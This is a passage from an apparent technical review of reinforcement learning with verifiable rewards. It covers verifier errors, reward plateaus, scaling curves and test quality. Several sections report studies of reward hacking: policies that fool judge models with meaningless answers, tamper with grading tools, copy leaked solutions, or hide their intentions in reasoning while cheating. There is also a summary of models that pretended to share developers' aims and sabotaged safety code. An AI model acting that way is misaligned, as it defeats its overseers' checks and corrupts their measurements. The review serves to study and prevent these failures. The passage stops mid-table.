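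None of this is visible in the training reward. Suppose the share of responses that are accepted rises from 40% to 60%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward goes up by 20 points, but the share of all responses that are correct falls from 36% to 30%. Moya and colleagues prove that, without other information about correctness, even a complete record of responses, grades and weight changes can't show whether some accepted responses are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all correct. Someone who knows the subject and reads the responses has that other information, so the proof is a reason to check a sample by hand.

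Occasional correct grading can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier once every ten steps, training that had plateaued was mostly just delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required correct grading every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that replacing a rule-based verifier with the language model that grades most accurately can backfire. Rule-based maths verifiers rejected about 14% of correct answers, usually because of an unexpected format, so the researchers had a judge model regrade the rejected answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using this combined verifier.

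With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the average score on six maths benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. Huang and colleagues then trained that judge specifically to grade answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it became more accurate:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Result when used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | Reward stayed close to the oracle |
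| The same model, trained to grade | 0.73 | 0.62 | Reward left the oracle near step 450 |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without written reasoning | 0.90 | 0.78 | Reward stayed close to the oracle |

GPT-4o served as the oracle, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders.

With the specially trained judge, the policy learned to submit meaningless responses that the judge accepted. The training reward jumped while the oracle reward fell steeply. The best version of the policy from before the fall scored 55.6, barely above the result for rules alone.

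A fixed test set mostly contains real attempts to solve the problem, so it can't show how a judge will grade unexpected responses. During training, the policy produces thousands of responses and repeats the kinds that the judge rewards. A judge can still be both accurate and hard to exploit, since xVerify-3B was the most accurate of the three judges and the policy didn't exploit it.

Testing judges with misleading responses helps, but it doesn't perfectly predict which judges a policy will exploit. One kind of misleading text fooled the ordinary judge 21.7% of the time, the specially trained one 35.0% and xVerify-3B only 0.2%. But the policy exploited the specially trained judge partly with another kind of response, even though that kind had fooled the ordinary judge about twice as often as the specially trained one in these tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak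 to find the ordinary judge's faults. If so, a stronger policy might exploit a judge that looked safe in this experiment.

### A logic checker that missed the point

A simple program can have the same weakness as a judge model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, each task describes some trains and the direction each one travels. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for every listed train, so it also accepts an answer that repeats those directions without giving a rule.

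The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one with this checker and one with a version that first renames the trains, which makes a restated list fail but doesn't affect a real rule. With the original checker, the training reward and the true reward rose together until about step 250. The true reward then levelled off while the training reward kept climbing, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With renaming, the two rewards stayed together throughout. The copies differed only in their checker, so this is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcuts, although it comes from one run of each.

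The evidence from released models is weaker. The paper describes shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but two of the OLMo models with that training took none in 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts in the study. OLMo-3 32B took none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, took 13. That fits the idea that further training can uncover a loophole, but the difference is small.

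### Does an error's structure matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate. Exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage. For example, faulty tests in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, inflated the training reward without lowering held-out accuracy.

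The experiments above support this, but the error rate still matters, since even random errors stop learning when J reaches zero. Gupta and Joshi write that, within each type of error, the rate determines how much the errors harm training.

Their conclusion is also easier to apply after training than before, because whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy. Developers often discover an exploitable error only during the run they wanted to protect. Chance also plays a part. In one study the survey covers, five of ten runs with the same judge model collapsed.

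Gupta and Joshi caution that, of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are in maths, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies differ so much, Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the results, not the size of the effects. They found no training studies of verifier errors in long agent tasks.

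### Cheating on software tasks

An agent with access to files, tools or the internet can sometimes pass a test by interfering with the grading or finding an existing solution. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. If such behaviour earns rewards, training will reinforce it, as it would any other false positive.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for this behaviour in software tasks. Its Qwen-Turbo model passed about 60% of all its attempts. Attempts that involved retrieving an existing solution made up 4.3% of the total, and 72.3% of them passed. Attempts that interfered with the grading tools passed 41.5% of the time. The team had already closed several known loopholes, which may be why interference didn't help. These are correlations, and a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

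The team then added a monitor to training. It compared each attempt's record of commands, files and network use with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when it found a match. Another AI agent regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new forms of cheating to the list. The table shows shares of all attempts, averaged over three software benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
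|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, but flagged as cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Flagged, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

Without the monitor, more than two fifths of passes involved flagged behaviour. The ordinary pass rate fell by almost 8 points with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

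The main weakness is that the monitor used in training was also used to determine which passes counted as clean. Training taught the policy to avoid whatever the monitor flagged, so any cheating the monitor missed would appear in the table as honest success. A review by people or a separate monitor would show how much of the 20-point gain is real. The concern has some basis. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier study in which a model under stronger training pressure learned to hide its intentions in its written reasoning while it went on cheating. The Qwen monitor checks actions instead of reasoning, so this disguise would not work, but a policy might still find ways to cheat that aren't on the monitor's list.

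### Cheating inherited from training examples

Before RLVR, developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues showed that this can pass on a habit of cheating. In their arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also tamper with the task's files. A separate check determines whether it actually solved the puzzle.

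Without an imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RLVR. The researchers then collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the flawed test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept involved cheating. Six models that had not cheated before imitated these solutions and then went through RLVR. Two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

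That resistance depended on how much cheating was in the solutions the models imitated. In another test, every model imitated 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three versions. The 5% version contained 100 examples of cheating, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original set, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

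Removing the cheating examples before imitation kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from cheating throughout RLVR and gave it the best true score of the methods compared, about 78%. Reducing the reward for detected cheating also worked. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it too, but the model's true performance fell sharply, reaching zero with the strictest wording.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with a set of examples, 10% of which showed cheating. Training on the flawed reward alone soon led to cheating. With an added learned reward for resembling the examples, the model cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. This can work when most of the examples are honest, but according to the paper, it won't always prevent cheating.

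### Cheating when honest reward is scarce

Loopholes give a policy a larger advantage on harder tasks. A cheat that always works earns a reward 20 times as often as honest attempts if those succeed 5% of the time, but only 1.25 times as often if they succeed 80% of the time.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. They deliberately gave Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B the ability to alter the grading, without suggesting that they use it. Training went through three phases, in all five runs of each model:

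1. For about ten steps, the models often tried to cheat, but mostly failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mainly attempted honest solutions and rarely succeeded.
3. They then returned to cheating in a way that worked, and it took over.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without the access it had during training, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had it.

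Easier problems kept Phi-4-mini from returning to cheating, but not Llama, which still solved fewer of them. Easier problems also differ in other ways, so Wu and Tang kept the problems the same and limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This is good evidence that a shortage of rewards for correct solutions causes the return to cheating, at least in small models with an obvious loophole. Trainers who make tasks harder therefore have more reason to check them for loopholes first.

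### Does learned cheating spread?

Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on their puzzle carried over to ordinary programming. They had another model judge whether HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests solved the problem or only exploited the tests. The share judged to exploit the tests rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models used different methods from those they had learned on the puzzle, which suggests a general tendency to cheat. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

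*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a much wider effect. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings by pretending to share their developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code meant for safety work.

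Later work supports part of this picture but doesn't settle how general it is. The HumanEval results show cheating spreading from one kind of programming task to another in much smaller models, but they involve no sabotage or deception of developers. Khalifa and colleagues treat cheating as a separate problem that needs only a loophole, whereas they think sabotage and deception imply that a model is pursuing its own aims. They leave open whether inherited cheating can lead to sabotage or deception.

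They also tested inoculation prompting, a method from other researchers that adds an instruction during training allowing the model to use the loophole, then removes that instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model connect cheating with the instruction instead of adopting it as a general habit. On the puzzle, the method nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone. But it also held back honest problem-solving early in training, and the model only partly recovered, so removing the cheating examples beforehand worked better.

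## Why does reward level off, or rise without better held-out results?

Trainers usually watch the average reward on training tasks and the score on held-out ones. If reward levels off, the policy may have mastered its tasks, the remaining tasks may be too hard or faulty, or the verifier may accept almost anything. If reward keeps rising while the held-out score doesn't, the policy is improving at something the held-out tasks don't measure.

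### Why reward goes flat

An average reward doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. If it levels off at 0.6, the policy may be passing 60% of the tasks every time and the rest never. No group then contains both passes and failures, so the policy has stopped learning under GRPO. Or the policy may be passing every task 60% of the time, in which case 98% of groups of eight are mixed. The second pattern also appears if the policy solves every task but the verifier rejects 40% of correct responses at random.

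Pass rates for individual tasks narrow down the cause, and reading some responses usually settles it.

| Cause of flat reward | Pass rates of individual tasks | What a closer look finds |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has mastered the tasks | Nearly all close to 1 | Passing responses are correct |
| The verifier accepts nearly everything | Nearly all close to 1 | Many passing responses are wrong |
| The remaining tasks are too hard | Some close to 1, others at 0 | Failing responses are wrong, but a stronger model can pass honestly |
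| Faulty tasks set a ceiling | Some close to 1, others at or near 0 | Correct responses fail |

Task selection can also make reward level off. Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every rollout passes, so the average reward over the remaining groups stays below 1 however good the policy becomes. Some environments are designed to get harder as the policy improves, which also holds reward down. Measuring reward on a fixed sample of training tasks avoids both problems.

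### The ceiling that faulty tasks set

Suppose that 15 of 100 training tasks have tests that no response can pass by following the instructions. A policy that follows the instructions and solves everything else stops at an average reward of 0.85. If reward then climbs to 0.90, the extra 0.05 must come from the faulty tasks, so at least a third of the attempts at them now pass. If f is the share of faulty tasks and R the average reward, then

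pass rate on faulty tasks ≥ (R − (1 − f)) ÷ f

The true pass rate on the faulty tasks is higher if the policy still fails some sound tasks. If the policy passes 95% of its attempts at sound tasks, a reward of 0.90 means that it passes 62% of its attempts at the faulty ones.

Gains above the ceiling therefore warn that the policy may be tampering with the tests, copying leaked solutions, or finding hidden requirements by trial and error, such as the misspelled message in the earlier example. After several passes through the dataset, the policy can learn what each faulty test requires, which raises reward but doesn't help on other tasks.

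A policy can exploit faulty tasks well before its reward passes the ceiling. If it solves 70 of the 85 sound tasks and exploits all 15 faulty ones, its reward is still only 0.85. The ceiling is also uncertain. If the 15% fault rate comes from checking 100 tasks out of a larger set, its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 23%, which puts the ceiling between 0.77 and 0.91. A separate reward curve for tasks with known faults gives an earlier signal, because a policy that doesn't exploit the faults should stay near zero on them.

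### Plateaus that end in a jump

Reward can also stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain this with a simplified task in which the policy starts from a given state and applies L operations in order. The policy is a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind most language models. It can already perform any single operation but has to learn which one comes next, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right. Leaving out lucky guesses, they show that

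reward ≈ m^L

learning signal ∝ m^L × (1 − m)

where m is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. At m = 0.8, the policy solves 33% of 5-step problems and 3.5% of 15-step problems, but only about one in 23,000 with 45 steps. At m = 0.98, it solves 90%, 74% and 40%. In the full theory, m is also lower for longer problems, which widens these gaps.

Practice on short problems raises m, which brings longer ones within reach, so the mixture of lengths works as a curriculum without anyone scheduling it. If each length is only two or three times the one before, the longer problems start to produce a signal while the policy is still learning from the shorter ones, and progress is smooth. If the jump in length is large, the policy has almost mastered the short problems before the long ones produce any signal. By then the factor 1 − m is tiny, so m rises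 slowly and reward on the long problems stays near zero. Once the success rate on them is noticeably above zero, it soon rises to almost 100%.

In a simulation with problems of length 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length carried over to the next. With lengths of 5 and 35, the policy learned the short problems but stayed near zero on the long ones throughout.

Huang, Wen and colleagues also trained two language models to multiply numbers, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and 1,000 updates. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero when trained only on five-digit numbers. They then trained each model on mixtures of lengths with either small or large gaps between them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small-gap mixture had every length from 3 to 9 digits, and the large-gap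 mixture had 3, 6 and 9 digits. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the mixtures were 4, 6 and 10 digits and 4, 10 and 18 digits. With small gaps, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous length did. With large gaps, accuracy on the second length went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero for the whole run.

The 1.5B model's results are the better test because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. The 4B model's large-gap mixture contains much longer numbers, which might be too long for the model to learn in any mixture. A length that stays at zero also confirms only the plateau, not the jump that should follow.

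With GRPO, a long plateau may become permanent. The theory uses the exact average update, which keeps improving the policy slightly even on problems it has nearly mastered. In practice, a group of eight samples on such a problem usually contains eight passes and produces no update. Hard tasks in practice may also need skills that no easier task teaches, a case the theory leaves out. Plotting reward separately for each difficulty level helps in deciding whether to wait or change the tasks. If success is moving up from level to level, waiting makes sense. If there is a wide gap in difficulty below the level that is stuck, adding tasks of intermediate difficulty is the obvious remedy.

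### Can early results predict the ceiling?

A developer would like to know where reward will level off before paying for the whole run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, models reward as an S-shaped function of the computing used, C:

reward = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply reward rises. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, the work behind this formula took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

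Under this formula, a recipe that learns quickly can end up behind. Suppose two recipes start at 0.3, both with B = 1. The faster one has a ceiling of 0.6 and a C_mid of 250 GPU-hours, and the slower one has a ceiling of 0.7 and a C_mid of 1,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe leads by 0.54 to 0.50. They are level at 2,000, and the slower recipe leads by 0.62 to 0.58 at 4,000. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend raising the ceiling first and improving efficiency second.

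The ceiling is hard to predict from the start of a run. With the same starting reward and B, a run with a ceiling of 0.5 and a C_mid of 500 reaches a reward of 0.318 after 50 GPU-hours, while a run with a ceiling of 0.7 and a C_mid of 1,000 reaches 0.319.

Many runs end too early to distinguish such curves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most runs covered only the early part of the curve, and only models with 20 million parameters produced enough data to fit the S-shape properly. The ceiling for those models was predictable from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

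*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that reward usually levels off at more compute than most training budgets allow. It compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which reward rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fit the observed data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in maths but less so in coding and planning. The simpler law has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a reward that can't exceed 1, and a close fit to the observed data therefore doesn't show where reward will level off.

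Even an accurate value of A doesn't show what causes the limit. The model is clearly one cause, since the survey reports that a larger model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the training compute. But a ceiling of 0.85 could also occur because 15 in 100 tasks are faulty. In that case, repairing the tasks would raise the ceiling, but using a larger model would not.

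### Why training reward can outrun held-out scores

A policy can memorise training tasks even though RLVR never shows it an answer. Each reward reveals whether a guess was right, and with eight rollouts per problem on each pass, the policy gets 160 guesses at every problem over 20 passes through the dataset.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports such a run, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set. Training success and MATH-500 accuracy rose together for the first five passes. After that, training success rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%. Over the whole run, the share of groups with seven or eight successes out of eight grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later rollouts went to problems the policy already solved almost every time.

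On two harder benchmarks, the last fifteen passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The policy learned to solve some new problems, but it lost more than it gained. Such losses barely affect pass@1. Sampling noise accounts for some of the changes, because a policy that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row 60% of the time. But noise produces apparent gains as well as losses, so it doesn't explain the overall decline.

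The paper's explanation is that a problem with even one success in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved within 256. More training on it can't raise pass@256 and only concentrates probability on solutions the policy already favours. To test this, the researchers restricted updates to problems with a particular number of successes. On the harder benchmarks, updating only on problems with no successes, by penalising the failed attempts, raised pass@256 above the starting model's score. Updating on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from problems with no successes because its advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group fails. The explanation treats each problem separately, although training on one can improve performance on others.

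Stopping early recovers some of the loss. In a variant that gives successes less weight, stopping after five passes instead of twenty raised pass@256 on MinervaMath, one of the harder benchmarks, from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. The best stopping point therefore depends on whether users will sample one answer or many. All of this evidence comes from one 7B model and one training set.

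Training on a few task generators causes a different kind of gap. The policy can do well on new problems from those generators but less well on other tasks, as in the earlier experiment with only eight environments.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined the model's weights to study the gap between training reward and test results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown puzzles, where the model must make a target number from a few given numbers. In a second run of each model, every ten steps they kept only the rank-1 component of each layer's accumulated weight changes, which is the strongest single pattern of change. The second runs had much lower training reward than the first but scored almost as well on test puzzles.

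Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, since much of the extra reward in ordinary training did little to improve results on new puzzles. This doesn't prove that the policy memorised anything. The simplified runs may have earned less reward only because they had to recover from an abrupt change every ten steps. The discarded changes also helped on other tasks. Removing them once, after training, lowered one RLVR-trained Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 78.2 to 74.6 on an instruction-following test and from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety test. For that reason, Ye and colleagues don't recommend their procedure for training models.

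Held-out scores may take longer to stall when the reward is more detailed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images, for 1,000 steps with ordinary RLVR and with rubrics. Each rubric lists criteria for one task. A program checks the criteria that have definite answers, a judge model grades the others, and a response that fails an essential criterion earns nothing. On many of the 15 benchmarks, RLVR scores rose early and then levelled off or fell, while rubric scores held up or kept rising for longer. One likely reason is that a rubric can still rank responses when they all have the right final answer.

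The averages from this study don't show that difference in stability, because Yu and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any later decline. Across three training sets, the best checkpoints averaged 77.7 to 78.2 with rubrics and 76.4 to 77.4 with RLVR, compared with 73.5 before training. They were chosen by their scores on the same 15 benchmarks, which inflates the results for both methods. The rubrics also came from stronger models, so they contained guidance that an answer key doesn't provide.

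### When the held-out score itself misleads

The held-out curve depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that many published gains partly reflect unequal testing. The clearest case is giving the trained model more attempts than the original. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem per attempt scores 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight, without any training.

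Tu and colleagues retested published models under one set-up, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. These are some of their results:

| Model | Benchmark | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

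Of the 14 scores compared, eight fell and six rose. On AIME 2024, six of seven fell. The comparison shows that scores depend heavily on the test set-up. On AIME, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The comparison doesn't measure how much RLVR improved any of these models, because that would require retesting the starting models in the same way.

Contamination can hide a gap between reward and held-out results by making held-out scores rise when they shouldn't. Given the first 80% of each problem, three Qwen models produced the right answer 58% to 60% of the time on MATH-500, but only 0% to 3% of the time on the newer AIME 2025. A Llama model scored 3% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2025. These figures alone don't prove memorisation, because AIME problems are harder and the Llama model is weaker at maths, but they are consistent with the earlier tests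 in which a Qwen model completed MATH-500 problems word for word.

Scores can also rise because a model starts answering questions it used to decline. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for the original model and 17.1% for the trained one. The trained model could therefore get more questions right in total without being more accurate, and it would also get many more wrong.

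### When both curves rise

In some runs, training reward and held-out scores do improve together. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run, which produced iCoder-27B. This model was built from Qwen3.6-27B to design computer chips and write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. After two other training stages, RLVR on 13,212 tasks raised average reward from 0.295 at step 20 to 0.446 at step 160. Over the same period, the average pass rate on six validation benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. The model gained the most where it had the most room to improve. Its score rose by 26.0 points on KernelBench, but by only 2.9 on VerilogEval, where it already scored 82.7%.

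The developers repeatedly remeasured each task's pass rate with the latest policy and moved training towards harder tasks as it improved, which addresses one cause of plateaus. Harder tasks would normally lower reward, so the rise in reward probably understates the progress. Most of the gain also came within roughly one pass through the data, which left little opportunity to memorise tasks and so raise reward without better held-out results.

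The developers also corrected the grading after early trials. The policy had earned rewards by calling an existing library to do the computation or by writing a kernel that only copied its input, so the final verifier gave such responses zero where the task forbade them. Some chip tests had counted as passed because they ended without reporting a failure, so the final version required an explicit pass. If a test crashed for reasons unrelated to the response, the trainer retried it. If the test still produced no result, the trainer excluded that rollout from the group's average and the update.

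The validation set also needed repair. A limit on prompt length had silently removed more than two thirds of the tasks in one benchmark, so its score covered only those with the shortest prompts.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues didn't run the full training without these measures, so it isn't clear which of them kept the training and validation curves close. Matching curves also don't prove that the grading is sound, since a fault that affects training and validation alike would raise both curves.

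*PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write scripts that install the software a project needs. To avoid running every script, they used a judge model to predict whether each one would work. Reward on the 228 training projects and 96 validation projects rose and then slowed or levelled off together, with only a small gap, but the same judge scored both sets.

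The results were more mixed when the scripts were run on projects from another benchmark. RLVR alone raised the number of projects the model set up within five attempts from 32 to 77. When the model had first learned from a larger model's scripts, RLVR raised this only from 98 to 103. On Terminal-Bench's 80 broader command-line tasks, the number solved within ten attempts rose from 8 to 9 with RLVR alone but fell to 4 with both training stages.

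### What to log

The two curves are easier to interpret if the trainer also records the following measurements.

| Measurement | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of each task before any filtering | Mastered tasks from a mixture of solved and impossible ones |
| Reward on a fixed sample of tasks, by difficulty level | A real stall from a change in the choice of tasks |
| Reward on tasks with known faults | Honest progress from gains above the ceiling |
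| A regular sample of responses graded by people or a different verifier | Correct responses from false positives |
| Scores on new tasks from the training templates and from other templates | Memorised tasks from narrow skills |
| Scores on tasks newer than the model | Better reasoning from contamination |
| pass@1 and pass@k for the starting and trained models, with equal attempts | New abilities from more consistent use of old ones |
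| Numbers of unanswered, cut-off and ungraded tasks | Changes in ability from changes in what the score covers |

Most of these take little extra compute, because training already produces the rollouts or the evaluation needs only a few hundred tasks. Pass@256 takes much more, but measuring it at the start and at a few later checkpoints is enough to show whether the policy is losing the ability to solve problems it once could.

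## Do stricter rewards generalise better?

A developer can make a verifier stricter by adding tests, refusing credit for partly correct work, or grading the reasoning as well as the answer. More thorough tests have brought gains of about two points on competition programming problems, but almost none on short, easy ones. All-or-nothing rewards have mostly matched or slightly outperformed partial credit. Rewards for good reasoning have changed what models write more than how often they answer correctly.

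### Thirty times as many tests on short problems

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures the effect of more thorough tests on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. MBPP has about 3 tests per problem, and the project that expanded HumanEval's tests generated about 105 extra tests for each MBPP problem. The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 problems. The only difference was whether programs earned a reward for passing the original tests or the extra ones. There were five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

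Before training, the researcher decided to count weak tests as harmless if they lowered scores on held-out problems by less than 1.5 points. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, from 50.4% to 58.8%, because they accepted programs that failed the extra tests. On 292 held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests led by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The held-out problems were also scored with the extra tests, which should have favoured the models trained with them.

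Results were similar for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although Llama's scores on MBPP alone varied too much to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

This is the most careful experiment on the question, but it involved very little training. Across the five Qwen runs, the weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. These were 8.82% of all rollouts, which implies a total of about 32,000 rollouts, or 6,400 per run. Training raised held-out scores by only about two points with either set of tests, so a lead of 0.75 points would still be more than a third of the gain. The experiment rules out a large loss from weak tests in short runs with small models, but not a loss that is substantial relative to the gain from such runs.

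### What the weak tests rewarded

About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. The researcher used written rules to classify all 2,821 of these failures and found that 47.6% of the programs were actually incorrect (95% confidence interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, which rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, or accepted only one of several reasonable conventions. Other programs ran out of time or memory.

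Under the first version of the rules, the wrong share was 68.8%, and it fell as the researcher found more faults in the extra tests. The experiment therefore compared a verifier with more false positives to one with more false negatives, which may partly explain why the results were so close.

A check that took little compute predicted where false rewards would occur before training began. The researcher sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's "leakiness" was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training, and the correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other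 173. About half of all the false rewards came from 18 problems. The check needs a second, better set of tests, and it does not predict how much harm the false rewards will do.

The share of false rewards stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter of the Qwen runs and 15.2% in the last. When correct and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to code that failed the extra tests.

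The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes as the trained ones. On 9 of the 11 problems the researcher examined, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'. On the problem with the most false rewards, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another. The policy had apparently not found a single trick to repeat, unlike the policy in the earlier arithmetic experiment, which repeated the word "python".

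Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models also showed no growth in false rewards. The DeepSeek result is fairly informative, but the Llama test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

### Better tests on competition problems

Competition problems are harder to test because a program can give the right answers and still be too slow. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A program that follows each path separately is fast enough on most random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that forms one long chain. This program would probably pass random tests.

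He et al. asked GPT-4o to describe flawed solutions to each problem and write programs that generate inputs to make those solutions fail. They ran human-written solutions on these inputs and used the outputs on which the solutions agreed as the expected answers. They then compared the new tests with those in TACO, an older dataset, using programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Of the programs that passed TACO's tests, 61% were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed the new tests. On the hardest problems, the figures were 18% for TACO and 56% for the new tests.

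The new tests also accepted 92% of correct programs, while TACO's accepted 79%. Because the new tests made fewer errors of both kinds, any benefit in training may come partly from rejecting fewer correct programs.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using the same model, but with DAPO instead of GRPO. Each version used 16 tests per problem, drawn from either the paper's own generated tests or the existing ones.

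Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B. A language model wrote nearly correct programs, then tests that each caught at least one of them. The researchers grouped the tests by which faulty programs they caught and chose from different groups, so the final set covered many kinds of mistake. They compared this set with four others, all with about 40 tests per problem.

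The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench after training with all-or-nothing rewards. Each study used different problems from that benchmark, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Model | Before training | Comparison tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
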